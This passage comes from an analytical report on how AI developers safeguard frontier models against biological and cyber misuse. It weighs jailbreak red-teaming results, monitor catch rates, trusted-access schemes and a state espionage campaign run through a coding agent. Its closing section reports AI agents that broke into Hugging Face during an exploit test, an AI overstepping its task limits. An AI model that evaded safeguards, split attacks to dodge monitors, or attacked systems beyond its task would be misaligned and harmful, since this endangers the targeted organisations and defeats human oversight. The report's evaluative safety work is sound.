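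But a Critical model is one that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or that completes the whole process by itself. None of the four proxies tests what an expert can do with Astra, and none connects it to laboratory equipment. At an OpenAI workshop, 25 scientists and biosecurity specialists discussed five bottlenecks to developing a novel threat: creative ideas, novel design, laboratory help, operational help and laboratory automation. The proxies address only novel design. Even for design, an expert with a laboratory might not need accurate predictions, since a rough shortlist of what to try could save months.

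The thresholds are also partly guesswork. OpenAI calls them preliminary and based three that it found difficult to set partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. Simple mistakes can also undermine tests like these. OpenAI retired an older test partly because some early versions of the model had used a label left in the test software to infer how many answers were correct.

SecureBio tested Astra separately and found progress that the proxies don't show. On a test of whether a model can rebuild specialised biological AI models from published papers, a version of Astra without refusals reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was also the first model SecureBio had tested to complete a protein-design task within the time and computing limits. A model that is mediocre at biological prediction could become more dangerous if it can build and run a specialised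 tool that is good at it.

The proxies are therefore some evidence that Astra is below Critical, but much weaker evidence than four failures out of four would suggest.

### Anthropic's judgements on CB-1 and CB-2

Anthropic has reached similar conclusions about its own models, though it has become less sure that they fall below its upper level, CB-2. *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on Anthropic's definitions, records that Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1 in April 2026. A model at that level can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make known weapons. In June, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* placed Fable 5 and Mythos 5 at CB-1 and below CB-2, but called the CB-2 finding "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". The company thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced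 attackers.

In July, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as CB-1 and not CB-2. It later released Claude Sonnet 5.5 as a CB-1 model with the same biological protections.

A model can significantly help well-resourced attackers and still be below CB-2, partly because of how the level is worded. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reports that Anthropic used to define the level by the help a model gives to moderately resourced teams with expert support. Under the newer definition, the model must be able to take the place of world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but it looks like a harder threshold to reach, because a model could make a team of good biologists much faster without being able to replace world-leading specialists.

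MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination* examines the public evidence for Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.1 was also below CB-2, and points out that the finding depends heavily on evaluations that take a lot of human work. As far as the reviewers know, Anthropic last introduced an automated CB-2 test in May 2026. Human evaluations are probably better at measuring what experts can do with a model, but they are slow, and Anthropic released several models that summer.

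### Constitutional classifiers

Anthropic relies mainly on constitutional classifiers to stop its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company writes down what is allowed and what is forbidden, generates examples of both, and trains classifiers on them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a large test of the first version. Anthropic told outsiders how the system worked, gave them ten forbidden questions, and offered a bounty for a universal jailbreak that would get the model to answer them. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying (90% interval: 3,242 to 7,417), and the researchers concluded that the classifiers had defended the model against universal jailbreaks.

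Further testing made this look too optimistic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that testers sent 695,000 queries to a system of the same design and found 13 serious weaknesses, meaning attacks that got useful answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Four of the attacks worked on all eight. They took an average of 27 hours to find.

The same Anthropic team then built several improved versions. Testers found two serious weaknesses in one version over 226,000 queries, about half the earlier rate, and the only universal jailbreak they found took 100 hours. A cheaper version had a similar rate of weaknesses, and nobody in the bounty programme found an attack that got the model to answer all the questions in full detail. But experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools, so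 the bounty results alone would have overstated its safety.

Testers spent over 1,700 hours on the final version of the safeguard and found no universal jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues do not report that outside experts broke it, though the history of the earlier versions suggests that someone eventually will. The first version refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic, while the final one flags 0.05%, which is low enough for a developer to keep it on for all users.

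The researchers also found that a successful jailbreak may leave the attacker with a worse model. One attack on Claude Opus 4 reduced its score on hard science questions from 74% to 32%, and another reduced it to 49%. An attacker who needs reliable advice about a delicate experiment might therefore get past the safeguards and still receive poor answers. But the gap between the two results shows that some jailbreaks reduce performance much less than others, and attackers can look for those.

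### How long an expert needs

UK AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. The forbidden information these attacks extracted was almost as accurate as answers from a similar model without safeguards. The institute also compared the biological safeguards of two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to defeat the first, using a publicly known weakness, and more than seven hours to defeat the second, which required a new attack.

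A fortyfold increase in six months is impressive, and UK AISI partly credits recent progress to additional layers such as Anthropic's classifiers. But seven hours is short compared with the laboratory work that would follow. UK AISI expects a novice to need far longer than an expert. Even if a novice needed 30 times as long (an invented figure), the jailbreak would take about 210 hours, or five weeks of full-time work, which someone willing to spend a year on a weapon could manage.

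The attacker would also have to avoid being noticed, and the safeguards probably help most by making this harder. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how UK AISI tested OpenAI's biological safeguards from May 2025. OpenAI gave the testers unreleased versions of its safeguards and models with some refusals removed, let them read its monitors' reasoning, and switched off its system for banning accounts. The testers sent in more than a dozen detailed reports, and OpenAI fixed weaknesses and let them try again. One group of faults had allowed forbidden material through without any monitor detecting it.

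By the end of testing, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. UK AISI concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger and that a real attacker would probably lose their account before finishing. That conclusion depends on the bans working, which these tests didn't measure. It also applies only to the person who develops the jailbreak, not to people who get a finished one.

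In February 2026, UK AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Attackers may therefore be able to replace some hours of expert effort with computing power, so those hours may become a less useful measure of a model's security.

### The newest OpenAI models

Astra resists biological jailbreaks far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, when OpenAI tests it without classifiers or other outside safeguards. On a fixed set of attacks, Astra refused 97% of high-risk biological requests and 98% of severe ones, while Sol refused 6% and 10%. OpenAI had chosen attacks that worked on earlier models, so the comparison exaggerates the improvement. But half of the attacks came from a program that was not used in Astra's training, which makes it less likely that Astra had just learned to recognise them.

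OpenAI also hired four private organisations to look for jailbreaks, and told them which safeguard had blocked each attempt. None of them found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI still expects some universal jailbreaks to exist for any model of this kind, and aims to make them hard to find.

SecureBio tested a safeguarded version of Astra with requests that it thought a model should refuse. Astra refused 83% of them, up from 66% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so about one in six got an answer without a jailbreak. Some of those answers may have been harmless, and OpenAI's policy may differ from SecureBio's view of what a model should refuse. Astra also refused about 5% of harmless requests, up from 1%. UK AISI had noticed the same inconsistency in other systems, which answered some malicious requests directly but blocked similar ones.

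Attackers can also choose among models. Three weeks after Astra, OpenAI released the cheaper GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, both of which it treats as High in biology. Luna refused 74% of high-risk biological attacks, compared with 97% for Astra on the same attacks. Yet Luna scored 49% on the virology questions, well above the 31% threshold. OpenAI also protects both models with classifiers, so these figures do not measure the chance of a successful attack. But a developer's safeguards against novices are only as good as those on its most weakly protected High model.

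There is some evidence from real users too. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had blocked scientists whose use of its models could have supported the development of biological weapons. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) reports five such cases. They show that account review can find worrying biological work outside a test and that a developer will act on it, but not how many cases Anthropic missed. It also matters that these users were scientists, because much of the reassuring evidence about safeguards concerns novices.

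### Removing dangerous knowledge

Filtering hazardous material out of the training data gives some protection against misuse even if the model's weights are published or stolen. It is also attractive as an extra layer on a hosted model, because it fails in a different way from refusals and classifiers. A jailbreak that gets past a refusal still can't extract knowledge the model doesn't have.

The evidence is thin. UK AISI reports early signs that removing certain harmful sources from training data can keep a model from learning dangerous capabilities while preserving useful ones, but says it is unclear how precise and effective this can be. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5* attributes the model's relative weakness in cyber offence and biological threats partly to Anthropic avoiding relevant training. If he is right, this may have lowered the danger, but Anthropic still placed the model at CB-1.

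Filtering is probably best at removing specific facts that have few peaceful uses. It is much less suited to removing the ability to work out why an experiment has failed, which OpenAI's High tests measure. Models learn this ability from ordinary biology, and a model without it would be much less useful to hospitals and drug companies. A model may also get the missing facts from a web search or from the user. If Astra can rebuild specialised biological models from published papers, it can recover some abilities that its training left out.

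### Protections outside the model

An attacker also needs materials, which some suppliers can refuse to sell. Companies that make synthetic DNA to order can check both the order and the customer's identity. Jailbreaking a model doesn't help an attacker pass this check, so screening could be the kind of independent layer that reduces total risk most.

DNA suppliers are not all required to screen orders equally well. Gounder sees gaps in the rules on DNA screening and argues that no legal protections back up what Anthropic did voluntarily. The US government has imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, to "tempered praise" from biosecurity experts, according to a report in *Science* listed by Homeland Security Newswire. A strict rule in one country doesn't cover suppliers elsewhere, and nobody has published figures showing what share of dangerous orders screening stops.

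Better models may also weaken DNA screening. SecureBio tests whether models can help someone evade it. A version of Astra without refusals scored 0.728, barely above GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.726, but it also produced the first answer to receive full marks on both of SecureBio's criteria. SecureBio's experts doubted that the answer would be efficient or reliable, so it may not work in practice. If such answers become reliable, an attacker with a universal jailbreak could get help with both the laboratory work and evading screening. The same jailbreak would then weaken both the AI company's safeguards and the DNA supplier's screening.

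RAND argues that no single safeguard can stop someone from trying to develop a weapon with AI. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* lists the layers RAND recommends instead: restricting access, screening the ingredients, detecting misuse, and deterring and responding to attacks. In RAND's podcast on this strategy, *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), host Deanna Lee describes an experiment in which scientists used specialised AI models to design entirely new viruses. Those viruses infect bacteria, not people, but the safeguards on chatbots such as ChatGPT or Claude don't control these separate tools.

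Some protections limit the damage after an attack. The British government is setting up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. As The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* explains, the lab will first work on detecting biological threats earlier and developing vaccines and treatments faster. This work would also help against natural outbreaks, and it would help even if every model's safeguards failed. But the lab will take years to build, and developers will keep releasing models in the meantime.

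### What this supports at High

The evidence reasonably supports OpenAI's approach at the High threshold, where the attacker is a novice. Novices in the trial who had AI models sent an average of 23 prompts a day, or about 900 each over the 39 sessions. Many of a real attacker's questions would look like ordinary laboratory problems. But if 20 of the 900 were recognisably dangerous, and monitors had an independent 50% chance of catching each one, the chance of missing all 20 would be about one in a million.

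A universal jailbreak would break that assumption of independence, because the same trick might hide all 20. So the case for releasing High models depends mainly on how hard it is for a novice to get such a jailbreak and keep it working. Tests by UK AISI and Anthropic suggest that this has become quite hard on the best-defended hosted models. But UK AISI found much weaker protection on some systems, and could defeat the safeguards on models with published weights very quickly.

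Models with published weights also limit how long the protection lasts. UK AISI's report put the best of them four to eight months behind the best private models. If that gap persists, a novice who can't get past OpenAI's safeguards could get a comparable model with no effective safeguards in less than a year. UK AISI still thinks the delay is useful, because governments and health services can use it to prepare. This is close to Mowshowitz's view that safeguards at the High level delay misuse. The evidence mostly supports him, though it also suggests that the safeguards delay novices using hosted models fairly reliably.

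The weakest part of the case is the age of the laboratory evidence. If a trial with 2026 models found that they made novices five times as likely to succeed, the same safeguards would leave roughly ten times as much added risk as under the 1.4-fold estimate, because the models would raise novices' chance of success by 400% instead of about 40%.

### What this supports at Critical

The evidence doesn't support relying on the same layers for Critical models. OpenAI and Anthropic both say their models are below that level in biology, so nobody has yet tested safeguards on a model that has reached it. Developers would have to extrapolate from tests designed around novices, and most of the reasons those tests are reassuring would no longer apply.

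An expert needs fewer answers than a novice and can judge which ones are wrong. Experts can also phrase their questions as legitimate researchers would, and may work for an institution that qualifies for trusted access. OpenAI limits its biology programme to organisations it has vetted, which should exclude most criminals. Vetting would be less effective against a scientist at a reputable institution who hides a harmful purpose, or against a government that runs its own research institute.

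The safeguards would also have to be much better. In the invented example, a weapon that could kill a million people required a failure rate of 0.05%. No published test comes close to showing that a complete system can achieve that rate against skilled attackers. UK AISI's experts succeeded against every system they tried, and SecureBio got answers to 17% of the requests it thought Astra should refuse.

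A Critical model might also carry out the whole process on its own if connected to laboratory equipment. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* finds no public evidence that an AI agent has ever started a biological-weapons project by itself. But if a model could do the laboratory work, people would no longer have to learn it slowly, and at the High level that slow learning gives monitors many chances to detect misuse.

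OpenAI is developing four detailed scenarios for Critical biological threats and has drawn up a longer list of possible safeguards, but it has not published the list or said how well any of the safeguards would have to work. Until it does, and until outside experts have tried to defeat them, a developer whose model reached the Critical level in biology would have no good evidence that its safeguards were sufficient. The doubts about Mythos 5 suggest that developers may soon have to decide whether to release such a model, possibly before their tests clearly show that it has crossed the threshold.

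## Cyber misuse: what the evidence shows

### How cyberattacks differ from biological ones

Criminals attack computers every day, but almost nobody tries to make a biological weapon, so developers have much more misuse to learn from in cybersecurity than in biology. They often have less time to stop any one attack, however, because a cyberattack can take hours instead of months. A failed cyberattack also usually has few consequences for the attacker.

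Most of these attacks fall far short of severe harm. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) separates everyday abuse, such as phishing and opportunistic ransomware, from sustained campaigns of espionage, disruption or large-scale theft. OpenAI looked at past incidents that caused severe harm and found that each required three skills: finding advanced exploits, carrying an attack through from start to finish, and working consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid discovery. A model with one of these skills helps a criminal somewhat, and could replace a skilled team if it had all three.

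Defenders need the same skills as attackers. Someone hired to test a bank's network looks for the same flaws as a thief, and may have to write a working exploit to show that a flaw needs fixing urgently. If developers block too much, defenders end up with worse tools than criminals who use unprotected models. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (August 2026) reported that many defenders were running into high refusal rates across the leading models.

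People can also repair much of the damage from a cyberattack. A company can restore its files from backups, replace its passwords and fix the flaw, but a disease that is already spreading has no comparable remedy. Still, no repair can make stolen information secret again, and patients can die when a hospital's systems fail. The worst cases that OpenAI planned for with Astra were an exploit that spreads by itself through widely used software, the disruption of industrial control systems, and an intrusion into international finance costing billions of dollars. A self-spreading exploit could do most of its damage before repairs began.

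### The first safeguards at the High level

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity. The model had passed all three of OpenAI's warning tests, so the company could no longer rule out that it had reached the High threshold, though there was no definitive evidence that it had. In one test, the model completed 80% of a set of attacks on simulated networks that had no defenders, up from 53% for its predecessor.

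The safeguards were fairly permissive. Any logged-in user could use the model's cyber abilities by default. Only people who often made high-risk requests had to verify their identity, through a programme that OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced the same day. The model refused plainly harmful requests. A fast classifier picked out conversations about cybersecurity, and a slower language model monitor checked whether they were dangerous. OpenAI also recorded strikes against each account and sent some risky requests to a less capable model.

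On a deliberately difficult test set, the slower monitor caught 77.8% of the dangerous user requests and 88.8% of the dangerous answers. About three in four of the answers it flagged were false alarms. OpenAI acknowledged that so many false alarms could delay reviewers in finding real attackers.

Outside testers attacked the monitor in two campaigns. In the first, they spent 1,375 hours and found six universal jailbreaks that worked on all six sample requests, or one every 229 hours. The more skilled groups found them faster. In the second, they looked for dangerous material that the monitor failed to recognise, and found 132 confirmed examples in 2,151 hours, or one every 16 hours.

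UK AISI developed a universal jailbreak in about 10 hours. The jailbreak succeeded on 77.8% of requests when given up to 200 tries at each. If every request had been equally hard, each try would have had about a 0.75% chance of success, so an attacker would usually have failed many times first, giving OpenAI a chance to notice. But some requests may have worked almost at once and others never, in which case the successful attacks would have left fewer failures for OpenAI to notice.

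OpenAI knew about the six jailbreaks when it released the model, but judged that they were no reason to delay the launch because other safeguards backed up the monitor and it would fix the weaknesses afterwards. Developers usually practise defence in depth this way, and doing so was probably reasonable for a model that might not even have reached the High capability threshold. But nuclear regulators' advisers reject the argument that a plant may keep running with one of its levels of defence missing, and the same argument becomes harder to accept for AI models as they improve.

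OpenAI published a list of the remaining risks. A criminal might get through the vetting for trusted access, or come back under a new name after a ban. An attacker might also divide a campaign into small steps that each look harmless, a danger OpenAI called "under-studied".

### GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6

With GPT-5.5, in April 2026, OpenAI began to reserve some abilities for users in its trusted-access programme. These included using AI agents to search for security flaws on a large scale and combining several exploits into one attack. GPT-5.5 was clearly stronger than GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex, neither of which had completed UK AISI's simulation of a 32-step attack on a company network. GPT-5.5 completed it in one of ten attempts. The attack would take an expert about 20 hours.

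UK AISI also tested the new safeguards. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, the institute's experts spent six hours developing a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious request OpenAI had given them, including in long tasks where the model used tools. OpenAI then made several changes to the safeguards, but UK AISI couldn't verify that the final version worked because the version OpenAI supplied had a configuration problem.

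OpenAI had some evidence of its own that the changes had helped, since the final version blocked all the serious cyber jailbreaks that its other outside testers had found and confirmed. But that shows only that OpenAI had fixed the attacks it knew about. When the model went on sale, nobody outside the company had confirmed that OpenAI had fixed a weakness that had exposed the whole range of forbidden cyber help.

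OpenAI was much stricter with GPT-5.6. Its *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* acknowledges that no single safeguard is enough against a determined attacker. The company added activation classifiers and reports spending more than 700,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a specialised AI chip) on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. The cyber safeguards on Sol, the most capable version, blocked about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models. That increase is hard to interpret because it could come from catching more attackers or from stopping more honest users. OpenAI admitted that the safeguards could hinder honest users, and it let them retry blocked requests on a weaker model.

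According to the GPT-5.6 system card, as relayed by the security vendor Penligent, UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. The jailbreaks worked throughout long tasks and did not seem to reduce the model's hacking ability. OpenAI reproduced and countered the jailbreaks UK AISI reported, but the institute expected more testing to uncover similar ones.

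In biology, UK AISI's experts needed far longer to defeat the newer of two systems. The cyber results show no such trend. Jailbreaking took about 10 hours for GPT-5.3-Codex, six for GPT-5.5 and in some cases "hours" for GPT-5.6. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because the February jailbreak needed many retries and the April one worked on every request. The testers may also have improved as quickly as the safeguards. Either way, the safeguards showed little measurable improvement against a determined expert in the first half of 2026.

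### Why OpenAI rated Astra Critical

The strongest evidence for Astra's Critical rating comes from two projects that OpenAI's experts supervised. The experts gave Astra a goal, the target's source code and standard research tools, and let it use up to 64 AI assistants. They watched for safety problems but contributed no ideas.

OpenAI reports that in one project, Astra produced a working attack on a widely used web browser after 29 hours. The experts then realised that the version it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the public release. They asked Astra to adapt the attack, and it succeeded against the public release after another 12 hours. In the other project, Astra took less than 12 hours to find an unknown flaw in a hardened operating system and use it to give an ordinary account full control. In April, GPT-5.5 had found promising flaws in similar software but had not turned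 any of them into a complete attack by itself, mainly because it was bad at choosing which leads to pursue.

Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser component into working exploits. This score is weaker evidence than it looks because in one task, Astra failed with the flaw it was given, then used a different published flaw it remembered. OpenAI therefore built a second test from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra succeeded 31.5% of the time, compared with 5.5% for the cheaper GPT-6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws during the test.

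Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, found a similar improvement. Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's definition of Critical refers to "many" hardened critical systems, so the rating depends heavily on what OpenAI's own experts saw. The rating still seems right, because Irregular may have given the model less time or help, and a model that can break into a current browser by itself is dangerous enough to justify the stricter duties.

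These tests also give some support to relying on monitors. An attacker needs only one finished exploit, but Astra took 41 hours and used many assistants to produce the browser exploit, which gives a monitor many chances to detect the work. A jailbreak would have to keep working that whole time. However, UK AISI's attacks on GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 did work in long tasks, and future models will probably finish the same job faster.

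### What the 91.5% refusal rate measures

On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. As with the biological jailbreaks, OpenAI designed the prompts to defeat earlier models, so the comparison is somewhat biased against Sol.

A refusal rate of 91.5% means that 8.5% of the attacks worked. If an attacker could make ten independent tries, each with that chance of success, the chance that at least one would work is:

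1 − 0.915¹⁰ = 0.59, or 59%

This matches Sol's refusal rate only by coincidence. By the same calculation, at least one of ten tries against Sol would succeed 99.5% of the time. Allowing for the uncertainty in the test, the figure for Astra is between about 44% and 71%.

OpenAI measured this failure rate on the model alone, without the classifiers, the account checks or the threat of a ban, and used prompts far more hostile than ordinary traffic. If the classifiers stopped 90% of whatever gets past the model, the success rate per try would fall to 0.85%, and at least one of ten tries would succeed about 8% of the time. If the prompts that fool the model are also good at fooling the classifiers, so that the classifiers stop only half of them, that figure would rise to about 35%. Both classifier rates are invented, but they show why the refusal rate isn't enough to judge whether Astra's safeguards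 are sufficient.

On a scale where 1 means every answer was safe, Astra scored 0.970 on cyber requests drawn from real chats, slightly below GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.983. On realistic tasks where the model acts as an agent, it scored 0.997, above Sol's 0.985. The gain on agent tasks seems to outweigh the loss on chat requests, since the most dangerous cyber misuse would probably involve agents.

### Astra's other safeguards

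When an activation classifier raises a flag, the system can pause the answer while a second check decides whether the content is harmful. The slower monitor, which reads the conversation, is less clearly an improvement. OpenAI reports that it performs about as well as GPT-5.5's monitor, although Astra is a much more dangerous model.

OpenAI has done more to treat accounts differently. For higher-risk accounts, Astra refuses most dual-use cyber work, meaning work that could serve either attack or defence. Monitors also use more context from across these users' conversations, which should help against someone who divides an attack into harmless-looking pieces. These safeguards apply only after an account has given OpenAI some reason for suspicion. A patient attacker with several clean accounts might avoid suspicion until late in the project.

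OpenAI's internal red team could read Astra's reasoning and the safeguards' private rules, which real attackers can't. The team retried old cyber jailbreaks and systematic variations of them, and none produced a working exploit on ExploitBench. But when it searched for new methods, it found jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits. OpenAI says it has countered these and is testing the fixes against new attacks.

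As in biology, the four private organisations that OpenAI hired found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. In cyber, those criteria include how much hacking ability the model keeps after the jailbreak. This is sensible, because a jailbreak that impairs that ability is much less useful to a criminal.

This is better evidence than OpenAI had for any earlier release. But the card's section on jailbreak testing contains no result from UK AISI, whose experts had defeated the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. UK AISI has the best record of defeating these safeguards, so its failure to do so here would have been stronger evidence than the same result from four companies that OpenAI was paying. Four teams' failure to find a serious jailbreak before launch is also weak evidence of what thousands of people will find in the following year.

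### Daybreak and its assumptions about users

OpenAI tries to avoid hindering defenders by giving them a less restricted service, now called Daybreak. It has had two levels since 10 August 2026, when OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) announced them. Daybreak Blue, meant for most defenders, initially offered GPT-5.6 Sol with weaker cyber safeguards. Daybreak Red gives advanced testers GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version OpenAI trained specifically to find and exploit flaws. CyberScoop reports that this version is less likely to refuse dual-use work.

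Blue greatly increases the share of cyber requests that Astra will complete. Astra completes 2.4% of requests for a working demonstration of an exploit without Blue and 92% with it. For simulated attacks of the kind that companies commission on their own systems, completion rises from 7.4% to 76.9%. OpenAI found that even with Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of the requests in a separate test of advanced cyber work. Many of those requests fall outside what Blue is supposed to allow.

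To prevent people from misusing its models to write exploits, OpenAI now relies heavily on deciding whom to admit to Daybreak, while for everyone else it relies on refusals. This assumes that OpenAI can judge people's purposes from their identities and employers, that the people it admits will attack only systems they have permission to test, and that nobody will steal their accounts. OpenAI requires extra account security from individual Blue users, restricts high-risk organisations and countries, and continues to monitor people after admitting them.

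Each assumption will sometimes fail. Suppose Daybreak has 20,000 users, and each year one in 2,000 turns dishonest or loses control of an account. OpenAI would have ten dangerous accounts a year, each allowed to do most of what a public user would need a jailbreak to do. Monitoring would still help, but a thief using a security tester's account to attack a bank may look much like the tester doing the job.

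The programme also reaches people with whom OpenAI may have had no direct contact. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (June 2026) reported that approved security companies could build the trusted version of GPT-5.5 into the products they sell. This gives better tools to many organisations that would never apply for access themselves, perhaps including small hospitals and local councils. It also means that OpenAI relies on the security companies to know their customers.

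OpenAI first let a small group of testers use Astra for the most advanced cyber work and planned to extend access through Blue later. Axios reports that the company acknowledged this would also block some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to fix their systems. If OpenAI is right that the same abilities help defenders, each week of restricted access harms security in some ways while protecting it in others.

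### An espionage campaign and how Anthropic responded

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in only for a few important decisions.

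The model's refusals failed to stop the attackers from using it. Anthropic detected the activity in mid-September 2025, after the attacks had begun. Over about ten days, it investigated their extent, banned accounts as it identified them, warned the affected organisations and contacted the authorities. This probably prevented further break-ins, but it could not undo earlier ones or recover stolen information.

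The case supports the view that developers will see smaller incidents before a disaster. It also shows that a well-funded government will use a hosted American model despite the risk of getting caught, so developers can't assume that only amateurs will try. The attackers used Claude, which was weaker than Astra and sometimes gave them passwords that didn't work, slowing them down. Astra could repeat its 41-hour browser project five times in ten days, so a developer with a Critical model would have to act faster.

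As with the biological cases, nobody knows how many attackers Anthropic missed. Attackers who run a downloaded model on their own computers do not appear in a developer's records.

### How far behind the open-weight models are

The safeguards on a hosted model matter less once criminals can download an equally capable one. In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two leading open-weight models, performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months before them. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

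The estimated gap depends on the kind of test. On 70 short tasks covering particular hacking skills, GLM-5.2 matched models four months older, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one five months older. In longer simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 was nearly seven months behind, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a model that was seven months older and had not been among the best. UK AISI gives the longer attacks less weight because it had fewer of them. But the longer attacks are closer to what a real attacker has to do, so the larger gap may be the one that matters.

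Neither model's safeguards hindered the testers much. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused, the testers asked again. At list prices, one long simulated attack cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and about $85 with the closed models of similar ability, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with a closed model.

UK AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will match the large jump in cyber ability in April 2026 from Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. A later test suggests open models may need longer to match it. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 at developing exploits but was well behind the leading American models and could not complete the hardest stages. Kimi K3 also helped with attacks without objecting.

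### Whether defenders can repair enough in time

If the same gap applied to Astra, criminals could download a comparable model between January and April 2027. OpenAI's safeguards would have to hold for four to seven months, and in that time defenders would have to find the flaws such a model could exploit, write fixes and install them.

AI can speed up the first two steps considerably. After Astra broke into the browser and the operating system, OpenAI had it write reports and fixes for the flaws it had found. Installing the fixes is slower, because somebody has to update each machine and check that everything still works. In March 2017, Microsoft released a fix for a flaw in its software, but many organisations hadn't installed it by May, when the WannaCry worm used the flaw to disable computers around the world, including in British hospitals.

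How much a delay helps depends on how quickly people install the fix. The table uses invented periods to show how many machines would still be vulnerable after four and seven months if half of the remaining machines received the fix in each period.

| Time for half of the remaining machines to get the fix | Still vulnerable after 4 months | Still vulnerable after 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Half a month | 0.4% | Less than 0.01% |
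| 2 months | 25% | 9% |
| 12 months | 79% | 67% |

Browsers and phones that update themselves probably belong near the top of the table, so a few months' delay could remove most of the danger from any flaw that defenders find in them. Factory equipment and old hospital systems may belong at the bottom, where the same delay achieves little. These figures are also based on the fix being ready on the first day. If finding the flaw and writing the fix took two months, 50% of machines in the middle row would still be vulnerable after four months and 18% after seven.

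Publishing a fix can make machines that haven't installed it less safe, because it shows attackers where the flaw was. ExploitBench directly tests whether a model can write an exploit when given a known flaw and its fix. Astra's perfect score may partly reflect memorisation, but models are clearly getting good at this, so organisations that are slow to install fixes will have less time to do so than they used to.

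Defenders may also be losing an advantage. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6, its tests suggested that the model was better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks, and OpenAI warned that this advantage might shrink. Astra turned the flaws it found in a browser and an operating system into working attacks within days. OpenAI went from its first High cyber model to its first Critical one in seven months, so defenders may still be fixing the flaws Astra can find when a better model finds more.

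The delay therefore helps protect software that its makers can update quickly and centrally, but it does much less for the old systems that some essential services run on. Those services need protection that doesn't depend on finding every flaw, such as disconnecting critical equipment from the internet and keeping backups that an intruder can't reach.

How much anyone gains also depends on when defenders get the model. Other developers' progress largely determines when criminals will have something like Astra. OpenAI can't change that date much, but it can choose when defenders start. If vetted defenders had to wait two months for Astra's full cyber abilities, they would lose between two-sevenths and half of the time the safeguards were supposed to give them. If the companies that maintain browsers, operating systems and cloud services got supervised access before the public release, they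 would have a longer head start without any safeguard having to last longer.

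## Harm by the model itself: what the 2026 incidents show about layers

Identity checks and bans do little to stop a model from attacking a system nobody asked it to attack. The main protections against such attacks are alignment, isolation, monitoring and people who can stop the model.

Isolation and monitoring both run on software, and a model at the Critical level in cybersecurity may be able to break into that software as it does into other hardened systems. Unlike reactor fuel, which can melt through a barrier, such a model could also search the barrier for weak points. Its hacking ability is therefore a possible common cause of failure for every software safeguard, and adding another may help less than it would if the safeguards failed independently.

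Unlike a barrier, reliable alignment would keep a model safe even if the model could escape. But the Hugging Face incident of July 2026 shows that training can make a model both better at escaping and more likely to try.

### The test and the missing safeguards

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks on practice targets. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), most of the activity came from a research model that the company never intended to release. It was about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

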